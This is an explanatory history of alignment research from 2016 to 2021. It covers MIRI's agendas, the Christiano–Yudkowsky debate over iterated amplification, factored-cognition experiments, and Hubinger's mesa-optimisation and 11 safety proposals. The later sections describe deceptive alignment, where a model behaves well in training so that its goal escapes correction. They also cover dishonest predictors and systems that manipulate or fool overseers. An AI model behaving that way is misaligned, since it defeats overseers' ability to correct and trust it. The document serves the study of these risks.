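Some of the problems address the same danger in different ways. MIRI's *New paper*, which introduced the full agenda that July, uses the example of a cooking robot that has an understocked fridge and could cook the cat. A robot that notices ambiguity would ask its owner whether cats are food. A robot with conservative concepts would assume that they are not, because recognising too few things as food is safer than recognising too many.

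Although the agenda was about machine learning, its standards were much stricter than those of ordinary engineering. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They wanted these because even a small mistake can be catastrophic where safety is critical. They also warned that a more capable system is more likely to find loopholes in its training, such as a glitch in a video game that gives a very high score.

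*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, another agenda from the same summer, by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others, covered some of the same problems but started with those that applied most directly to existing systems. According to MIRI, agent foundations started with the least understood problems, because those were likely to need the most work and to change people's view of the rest. The machine-learning agenda fell between the two.

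This agenda is easy to confuse with prosaic alignment, which Christiano proposed a few months later, because both allow that AGI may develop from current machine learning. But Christiano also hoped to align such a system without any deep new insight into intelligence. MIRI's staff later explained that their agenda had not assumed this was possible. They thought that studying learning systems might lead to the insights they believed alignment would need.

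The agenda did not last long. Taylor, who had come to think around March 2016 that safety researchers should pay more attention to machine learning, explained why she left the project in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the agenda's title). MIRI's researchers mostly felt that the eight problems were not yet tractable enough to deserve a heavy focus, and some of the people who would have worked on them left. In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new research. It gave up its own work on machine-learning systems before producing much, so the agenda's end is weak evidence about how hard the problems are.

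### Dewey's evaluation and Soares's reply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an evaluation of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours, including conversations with MIRI, trying to write a detailed case for the research, but had settled for a simple one. This was that if people don't know what they are doing when they design an advanced AI, they will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

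Dewey estimated that, if little other alignment research took place, mature agent-foundations research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for other research, which he thought would make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

Dewey's main doubt was whether a complete mathematical theory of ideal reasoning would apply to real AI systems. He knew of no case in which one had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in such a system. The closest existing work was AIXI, Hutter's description of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their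 work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming. The theory might also take too much computation to approximate, or describe reasoning in terms that do not fit what happens inside a neural network.

Few AI researchers were enthusiastic either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical research. Dewey admitted that this evidence could be misleading, because few professional philosophers had taken up what he believed was a very significant advance by MIRI in philosophical decision theory. But he doubted that poor communication fully explained the lack of enthusiasm, since the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and researchers had shown much more interest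 in other problems MIRI had raised, such as corrigibility.

Dewey found an alternative that came largely from Christiano more promising. Designers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when it is unsure. The system could then reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would not need to imitate people perfectly, because even a vague understanding of them is enough to see that they would not approve of being killed. If a lack of theory did cause problems, Dewey expected some to show up in earlier and weaker systems, but he was fairly sure that others would not. He called these arguments loose and said that very little work had tested them.

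Even so, he wanted to fund some of MIRI's work, because nobody else was likely to do it and a 10% chance of significant help was valuable. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for more of this research.

Soares replied that Dewey's summary was decent, but he rephrased the point about mistakes. He said that many mistakes that seem small early in the design make the resulting system extremely difficult to align, as with the strings in C. He did not think that an AGI's code had to be bug-free or come with a safety proof. A system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work, though it might instead be so obviously misaligned that its developers would see that they must not use it.

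Soares described the two failures he would most expect from a safety-conscious AGI project. The team might never manage to build AGI, or it might find that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. In both cases the project stalls, which is not itself a catastrophe. Stalling is dangerous mainly if less careful developers are also trying to build AGI, so his argument depends on how much time a careful team would have.

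He also denied that MIRI chose its problems to prevent particular accidents. It studied logical uncertainty because every system that reasons realistically about the world has to deal with it, and he expected that understanding this reasoning would help with many kinds of failure. Dewey found this confusing, since Soares had also said that MIRI often concentrated on failures that were easy to foresee. Soares answered that such failures, including systems that learn to mislead their programmers, did shape MIRI's choice of research, but that a single open problem seldom corresponds to a single failure. On the lack of precedents, he pointed to Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose basic theories later engineers had found useful. These examples show that theory can help engineers, but not whether it would be ready in time for AGI.

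### Deconfusion and unpublished research

By 2018 MIRI called the goal of such research "deconfusion", which Soares defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that at the age of ten he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Similarly, Michael Faraday had filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations.

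Soares thought he was still confused about "optimization" and about what it means to aim a system at a task. A Go program reasons about a board, and there is no reason to fear that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some of the dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares could not say precisely what reasoning about the real world means, or why an ancient hunter's beliefs about a forest full of spirits count as a picture of reality when a chessboard does not.

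The new research had begun in 2017, alongside the work on agent foundations. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for optimisation that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. MIRI did not expect to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares said the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. The work involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as an unusual type of mathematician.

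MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It worried that an idea about alignment might help others build more powerful AI. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It keeps track of errors but does not make computers faster, and MIRI would gladly publish discoveries like that. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to developing the machine-learning methods that can. Since nobody can easily tell in advance which kind of discovery an idea will lead to, he preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a long time.

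MIRI had other reasons for the policy. Researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to consider the consequences of publication, and writing papers took time from research. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get criticism and raise money. Outsiders also could not judge the work that MIRI's leaders considered their best. Soares admitted that even inside the institute, most of the evidence of progress consisted of abstract arguments with only weak support from demonstrations.

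Soares thought most people concerned about AGI were trying to influence the field, while MIRI wanted to take "a straight shot" at the central problems. He named Christiano as a first-rate researcher outside MIRI who was also working directly on those problems.

### Four arguments for the same research

People who defended MIRI's research sometimes did so for different reasons. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorted the published and informal arguments into four groups.

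The most modest argument for the research is that it has some incidental use. Wei Dai, for instance, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a faulty way of making decisions might fail. He did not claim that this was the best research to do, and he had stopped working on it himself because it might speed up AI more than it improved safety.

According to all the other arguments, alignment is hopeless without the research. Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI made the deconfusion argument, that people need to be much less confused about minds and agents, though an incomplete theory might be enough. Shah objected that an imprecise theory is too far removed from real systems to help align them. Ngo pointed out that work on machine-learning systems also makes people less confused.

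A stronger argument is that researchers can find a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Demski, by then a researcher at MIRI, thought this would eventually be possible. The most demanding argument is that they can find a theory that predicts roughly what any advanced system will do, including one that engineers trained without understanding it. Rice and Manheim compare the difference to that between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. Building an agent from the ground up requires people to understand one advanced system well, whereas prediction requires them to understand every such system.

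This distinction matters for prosaic alignment. If companies build AGI by gradient descent, a theory that covers every design would help with the system they already have, but a theory of some other design would help only if they could be persuaded to switch. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, advocated the prediction argument, but Rice and Manheim found no one at the institute who made it. They suggest that critics such as Dewey sometimes attributed this more ambitious aim to MIRI. Dewey's objection that the theory might take too many resources to apply still counts against any plan to build a practical system from it, but it is weaker against the claim that people must first become less confused.

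### MIRI's verdict on its own work

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations outside gradient descent had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. The researchers had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute would scale back the work and look for approaches more likely to succeed.

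A lack of money does not seem to have been the cause. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for something new. Work on agent foundations continued. Garrabrant, for example, had just published a mathematical framework for describing agents without assuming in advance where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

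The failure is weak evidence about whether Christiano's approach would work, and MIRI's leaders remained quite pessimistic about most other proposals. But it weakened their advice to spend the remaining years on theory. That advice made sense only if the theory could be ready before AGI, and MIRI's leaders judged their own attempt to replace gradient descent too slow. Most of the research was private, so outsiders could not check which of Soares's three explanations was right.

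## The 2018 exchange over iterated amplification

While MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, Christiano worked on a way to use it for tasks whose results people cannot judge. His proposal, iterated amplification, was to use AI to extend human judgement. Yudkowsky set out his objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano answered them one by one in the same text.

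### How the scheme works

A person receives a question that is too hard for her. She splits it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines their answers to answer the original question. Engineers then train a new model to predict the answer that the person and her assistants would give together. The new model answers without splitting up the question, and it becomes the assistant in the next round. The teamwork is called "amplification", and the training of the new model is called "distillation".

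*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the scheme on several puzzles. One amounts to following a trail through 64 lockers, each containing a slip with the number of the locker to open next. Suppose a person has time to open only two lockers per question. In the first round, when she doesn't yet need help, someone asks her where two steps from locker 3 lead. She opens locker 3 and finds a 7, opens locker 7 and finds a 2, and answers "2". After many such answers, a model learns to answer two-step questions by itself.

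In the second round, the question is where four steps from locker 3 lead. She asks one copy of the model where two steps from 3 lead, and it answers 2. She asks another copy where two steps from 2 lead. Locker 2 contains an 8 and locker 8 contains a 5, so a well-trained copy answers 5, which she gives as her answer. The next model learns to answer four-step questions directly. A third round would cover eight steps and a sixth round 64, though she never combines more than two answers. Mistakes also accumulate, so if the model gets 99% of two-step questions right, four-step answers that combine two of them will be right only about 98% of the time.

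A computer can check the answer to the locker puzzle, but the scheme is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked that way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Engineers could train a model to copy a planner's judgement, which may be poor, or wait ten years to see how a design turns out. With amplification, the planner would ask copies of the model to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks. These questions can be split further, for example into the costs of construction, maintenance and disruption. The planner then decides how much disruption a faster journey is worth. The next model learns to predict her final answers, so it should pick up her values along with her skill, and nobody has to write down an objective for it to maximise.

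Splitting a task among copies of a model does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them.

### The comparison with AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games, improves in a similar loop. Its network suggests moves, and a search program uses them to explore many continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program then trains the network to predict what the search would choose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano suggested that researchers could build candidate solutions to the alignment problem directly into this design and find out immediately what works.

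Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo stays on course because the rules of Go determine who has won, which always gives its training an outside standard that amplification lacks. OpenAI noted the same difference when it described iterated amplification, saying that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, whereas amplification has to build one up.

To show why this matters, Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing network that repeatedly updates its internal state and plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 updates. They then run the original from that state for another 200 updates, train again, and so on. But the original network may stop improving. The procedure has no access to the rules of Go, so it cannot detect whether further updates make the play better or worse. Yudkowsky concluded that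 amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could become very smart just by running for longer.

Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as she liked. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But Christiano had told him that each simulated person would work for only a day, since nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the first models would imitate people less capable than Christiano, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

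### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a large amplified team in which people did all the work. They would pass questions to one another for a day, and nobody would know the overall purpose. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who speaks only English sits in a room and produces good Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle argued that the room does not understand Chinese, because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thought that the room could understand Chinese even though the man does not, and that the man would then have no influence over it. If the room orders a meal, he can't make it order the food he likes, because he doesn't know it is ordering one.

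Yudkowsky argued that kind and honest people could operate the parts of a computer by hand and the program they were running might still do harm, because their kindness can only affect what they understand. He did not see how a large group of people of modest ability could together produce a powerful understanding unless they were, in effect, running an AGI that none of them understood.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He held that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation within the system. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat.

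Yudkowsky pointed out that a large enough team might run a search for whatever makes its members report the most approval. If the search was much smarter than the members, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would bring back the original problem. He thought they really disagreed about whether people can split up difficult intellectual work without such a search, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

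In the comments, one reader called it self-delusion to say that the pressure towards misalignment was gone, since even human employees often serve their own interests instead of their employer's. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He said it could return if the people in the system had to optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors, if ideas spread among them merely because they were good at spreading, or if the imitated people sometimes pursued harmful ends. He believed there were plausible ways to deal with these problems. Another commenter thought Christiano had only moved the problem, because the alignment of the whole now depended on the method of combining the parts, and finding a safe method seemed just as hard as the original task.

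### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation

Christiano had asked for an example of something his system could never do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error, while this method also uses the curvature. A table called the Hessian describes the curvature in full. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries, so the method avoids calculating it.

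Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain the method to someone who doesn't know calculus. In his challenge, each agent starts the day knowing arithmetic, can understand algebra by the evening, and then stops permanently. He could not see how any number of such agents would invent a method that requires calculus, except by mechanically following the instructions of a more intelligent program. If they did that, they could not tell whether anyone was using the invention for good or evil.

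Christiano proposed running the experiment. Machine learning in 2018 was far too weak for this task, but he expected to manage others that seemed harder to him. He did not know which tasks Yudkowsky would agree were harder.

A long exchange in the comments made the disagreement more precise. One commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working one after another, for a week each, could probably replace a single scientist who worked for a year. He was much more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and then add something, but one with ten minutes can only follow instructions, like a transistor in a computer.

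Christiano answered that a team could split the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one person can handle the first and another the second, and neither needs to keep the whole theory in mind. He argued that this works for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, because intuition only reaches the same results faster than the formal steps would.

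Christiano regarded creative insight as a harder case. A team could replace it with a search through a huge number of candidate ideas, but the search might turn up an idea that fools whoever evaluates it, so the evaluation would have to be secure. Skills that exist only in an expert's trained brain were also difficult, because nobody can extract them by asking the expert small separate questions. He thought the system would have to learn them again from data.

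### X and only X

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the person. Such an imitation would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose engineers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate program, check that it solves the cube, and give better scores to shorter solutions. But a program that scores well might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. The engineers can easily check that the program does X (solves the cube), but it is much harder to establish that it does only X, because they would have to rule out every hidden side effect.

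This gives an advantage to careless developers, who can train for X and stop there, while careful ones have to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to development.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he considered it implausible and had a different solution in mind. He called the first part informed oversight, a problem that also appeared in MIRI's 2016 agenda. An overseer judges a system's actions and can see how the system arrived at them. The two might share some of their weights, so that one part of the network acts and another explains the action. The overseer has to be smarter than the system it judges. Amplification is supposed to meet this requirement, since a person with many copies of the current model should be more capable than the model in training.

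Christiano also wanted methods for making systems reliable in the worst case, because even a good overseer could miss a system that misbehaves only in rare situations. Researchers might search for the situations in which a system is most likely to cause harm, prove that it will not cause harm, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it will not. He thought both informed oversight and reliability were hard problems, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

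### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky doubted that imitation could provide the protection he liked, partly because exact imitation is usually harder than doing better than the original. He argued that a Go program that could beat the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku would be easier to build than one whose games a scholar could not distinguish from Shūsaku's. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

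A system that imitated a person exactly would need to be able to represent something equivalent to a whole human brain, and Yudkowsky thought only a superintelligence could do this. The scheme would then need a dangerous, unaligned superintelligence before it could start. Other developers might also build a dangerous AGI well before anyone could build such a system.

If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that differed from him only in being five IQ points less intelligent would probably still be safe. A copy that was only good enough to fool a human judge could have any harmful property the judge cannot detect. Yudkowsky expected that a copy whose outputs were numerically close to Christiano's would also quickly lose protection against such properties, because a clever adversary can hide a lot in small changes.

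Christiano accepted the argument about exact imitation and said this was why he needed other solutions. He planned to use imperfect imitations and to rely on informed oversight and reliability to keep them from optimising for anything harmful. Such imitations would make many mistakes, which might leave the whole system incompetent, but he hoped to make it lose intelligence without also losing alignment. One commenter thought the imitation could be even rougher, as long as the assistants accepted correction and avoided catastrophes.

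In his reply, Christiano gave up perfect imitation, the part of the scheme that Yudkowsky found most attractive. A system that perfectly imitated a safe person would itself be safe. Safety instead depends on informed oversight and reliability, both of which Christiano presented as open problems.

### The cost of screening out bad predictors

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested a way to get honest imitations of human behaviour from untrusted systems. Engineers would train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, a person would do the task, and the engineers would discard the predictors that had been wrong about what the person would do. Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation as running one. He also estimated how much human work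 the screening would take.

Suppose that an amplified team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and that an attacker could corrupt the result by changing a billion of them. A dishonest predictor would then need to substitute a false message only once in a million times. It has to take the probability of the false messages from the genuine ones, so it gives each genuine message 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor would. Each comparison with a real person reduces its odds by that factor. After a million comparisons the odds have fallen to

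0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

or about 1/*e*. Seven million comparisons bring them down to 1/*e*⁷, which is less than one in a thousand.

With a million predictors, some dishonest ones can also gain by luck. If they bet differently on what people will say, as gamblers might on a series of coin tosses, about a thousand of them could end up a thousand times ahead of the rest. Cancelling this advantage takes another seven million comparisons, or 14 million in all. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of human work. Yudkowsky suspected that every bad predictor might need its own 14 million comparisons.

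Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples would be enough for each bad predictor. He described this as a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons, including that even a million might be too few. These collections were just one of three options he had listed, and he now had more hope for verifying systems and making their workings visible.

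Christiano was stricter than his critic, Yudkowsky, about how much slowdown was acceptable. Yudkowsky wrote that he might take an interest in a scheme about 20 times slower than its competitors. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". This follows from his requirement that aligned systems be competitive.

### What each conceded

Christiano called all of Yudkowsky's points legitimate difficulties and mostly agreed with his account of them. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. But he did not understand why Yudkowsky thought the difficulties were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He said he had been making steady progress, and he thought that any other approach to alignment would meet most of the same problems.

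Yudkowsky said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that AI could learn the required imitations before someone built a catastrophic AI, and that imperfect imitations would stay as good as the people they imitated. He would also have to believe that a team of these imitations could perform a "pivotal act", MIRI's term for an action that prevents anyone else from later building a catastrophic AI, and that the screening could work without unacceptable drawbacks. Until then, his objections amounted to the claim that the scheme could not produce an aligned AGI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence.

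Yudkowsky did not fault Christiano for lacking a complete solution, because no MIRI paper could align an AGI either. He considered an idea that squarely addressed even one difficulty to be a large and unusual achievement. He thought Christiano's idea that trustworthy imitation would prevent many of the usual failures might one day prove vital, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

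### Experiments on splitting up work

In the comments, Christiano said there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without each person acting like a transistor. If they could, he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one or two years.

That October, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the training procedure on five puzzles, including the locker puzzle and the search for the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Amplification learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split up a question for each puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The procedure can therefore work without an outside measure of success, at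 least when the method of splitting is sound, and the extra computation was well below the tenfold slowdown that worried Christiano. But a short program split up the questions instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Ought, a nonprofit, studied this question with human participants. Ought (2018) used the term "factored cognition" for answering difficult questions in small pieces, each handled by someone who does not know the overall picture. In an informal test in autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to the next. They started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, one faulty line of code was still there at the end of a chain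 of 41 people. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, so the result is weak evidence of what a practised team could do.

A more careful experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument if each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge rated a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if the judges rated every step likely enough. In debate between AIs, a related proposal, the judge usually sees the whole argument.

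The researchers analysed 49 arguments in this way. At their preferred settings, which they chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. But the judges disagreed widely, and under different settings accuracy fell to 55%.

Some of the errors arose because a review's meaning was spread over the whole text. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was mocking immature people in their twenties. This was clear from the whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters, but the opposing expert could not show it in a 200-character quotation. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help, but had not yet tried them. The experiment supports Christiano's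 view that people can find flaws in an argument they see only in part, but it also shows that they can miss a lot, even when the full text is only a film review.

Two years after Christiano's forecast, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared and suggested that they had not. Christiano answered that progress on questions easier than Hessian-free optimisation had been reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped". He said the slow pace had mostly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done.

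The following year, OpenAI applied the idea to a task of practical size. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarises short sections, then summarises those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the book. People supplied examples and compared the model's attempts at each stage. They could judge a summary quickly without having read the book because they had the summaries of its parts. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of alignment techniques for work that people find difficult or slow to evaluate.

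The summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. Another model that saw only the summaries scored competitively on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts. This was better evidence than the puzzles, since people did the judging and the material was real. However, a novel is unusually easy to divide, because its text already comes in order and the same instruction works at every level. A member of the team later wrote that they should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting up a task. Yudkowsky's example was harder to divide, since people inventing Hessian-free optimisation would first have to work out what the parts were.

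## How the proposals were compared, 2019 to 2021

The 2018 exchange concerned only Christiano's scheme and did not settle how an overseer could tell whether a capable system was hiding something. In 2019, researchers supported by MIRI explained how training might produce such a system. Their terms also made it easier to compare Christiano's scheme with its rivals.

### How training can produce another optimiser

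In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective. A bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. Many of the networks it produces are more like the bottle cap, but it could also produce a network that searches, as a chess player does when looking ahead. They named such a network a mesa-optimiser because it sits one level below the process that trains it ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

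A small model shows when training would favour such a network. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply *P* bits in total, and that the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different strategy. Finding a network that can do *x* bits of searching by itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training has to spread the rest over all *N* situations, but the network can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

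(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and training should favour the *x* that makes this total largest. If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best *x* for 10 situations is 5, and nearly all of the roughly 1,000 bits per situation come from training. For 100 situations the best *x* is 50, and the network's own search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. So the more varied the world, the more it pays to learn how to search. The researchers call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

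Like the maze network that headed for green lamps, a mesa-optimiser may have a goal other than the training objective, because gradient descent selects networks only for their behaviour. A substitute goal can have an advantage, because it leaves the network less to work out. Evolution selects for the spread of genes, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers her chances of having children twenty years later.

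The most worrying possibility is a network that has learned what the training objective is but pursues it only to keep its own goal from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot on a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and engineers correct the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes straight to B, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave its goal alone and it reaches B in the other three.

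"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that its goal is not corrected. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, know something about what training rewards, and expect the corrections to end. Further training may not change the goal, because gradient descent has little error to correct when the system already behaves perfectly.

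All of this work was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues did not think the systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimisers, and they admitted it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser. They also did not know whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent goal.

Researchers had already discussed the danger under the name "optimization daemons", mostly by comparing it with evolution. The new terms, inner and outer alignment, applied to any training scheme, so people who disagreed about the schemes could still use them. Christiano helped shape these terms by commenting on drafts of "Risks from Learned Optimization". The paper credits him with the distinction between a model adopting the training objective as a goal and merely knowing what it is.

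### Eleven proposals and four tests

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) used this vocabulary to compare ways of building safe AI with machine learning. He left out plans to replace machine learning with something else, which MIRI was then attempting. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at one proposal at a time, often without asking what goal the trained system would actually have.

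He judged each proposal by four tests. The first two were outer alignment, which concerns the training objective, and inner alignment, which concerns the goal the trained system ends up with. He got the other two by splitting Christiano's requirement of competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the work people want AGI for. These last two tests rule out building nothing, which is safe in itself but does not stop others from building something dangerous.

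Two kinds of safeguard recur in the proposals. The first is transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a network is computing. The second is relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the system is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers this estimate.

| Family | Proposal | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Many agents learn in a world that rewards honesty and cooperation, and people inspect the result |
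| Amplification | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A model imitates a person who has its help, and the two of them inspect it now and then |
| Amplification | Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The same, but the inspection is part of the training |
| Amplification | Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The model seeks the assisted person's approval and does not imitate her |
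| Amplification | Amplification with an added reward and relaxed adversarial training | The model also learns to help the person score well on some task |
| Amplification | Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training | The model learns to explain a second system, which engineers then discard |
| Reward modelling | Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | A system learns one task from human feedback and halts in unfamiliar situations |
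| Reward modelling | Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Earlier systems help people to give feedback on later ones |
| Debate | Debate with transparency tools | Two copies of a model argue before a human judge and inspect each other |
| Limited systems | Microscope AI | People study what a predictive network has learned and make the decisions themselves |
| Limited systems | STEM AI | A system solves problems in science, engineering and mathematics and never thinks about people |

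Hubinger warned that these were his own versions, which the inventors of the ideas might not endorse.

### Amplification with adversarial training

Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training is close to the scheme that Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about. With unlimited data and training, and if the training worked perfectly, the model would act like an enormous tree of people who pass questions to one another. Hubinger thought this made outer alignment more plausible, because only people do the thinking in such a tree, and engineers can choose and instruct them. But people can follow a harmful policy by accident, which also worried Yudkowsky, and a real model might behave differently from the tree.

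The model's inner alignment depends on the overseer, a person assisted by the current model. If she inspects the model only occasionally, she has to catch deception after it has begun, when the model may already be hiding it. If she guides the training throughout, she might steer the model away from deception before it starts. She could also enforce myopia, which is a simpler property. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what the tree of people would answer, and ignores the answer's consequences. However, the model may learn only to appear myopic.

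Hubinger expected imitation to be a practical way to train systems for intellectual work such as making decisions, but not for controlling a robot's fingers. Constant oversight would take more resources, but it would also make the model more likely to pass the inspection. The system could do any task that people can break down into easier questions. If some problems need an insight that no tree of people can replace, the system will fail at them. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection, using Hessian-free optimisation as his example.

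### Debate with transparency tools

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate in 2018. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, compared it with amplification in her interview with Filan, using the example of choosing a destination. In amplification, a trained model handles small parts of the choice, while in debate two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's.

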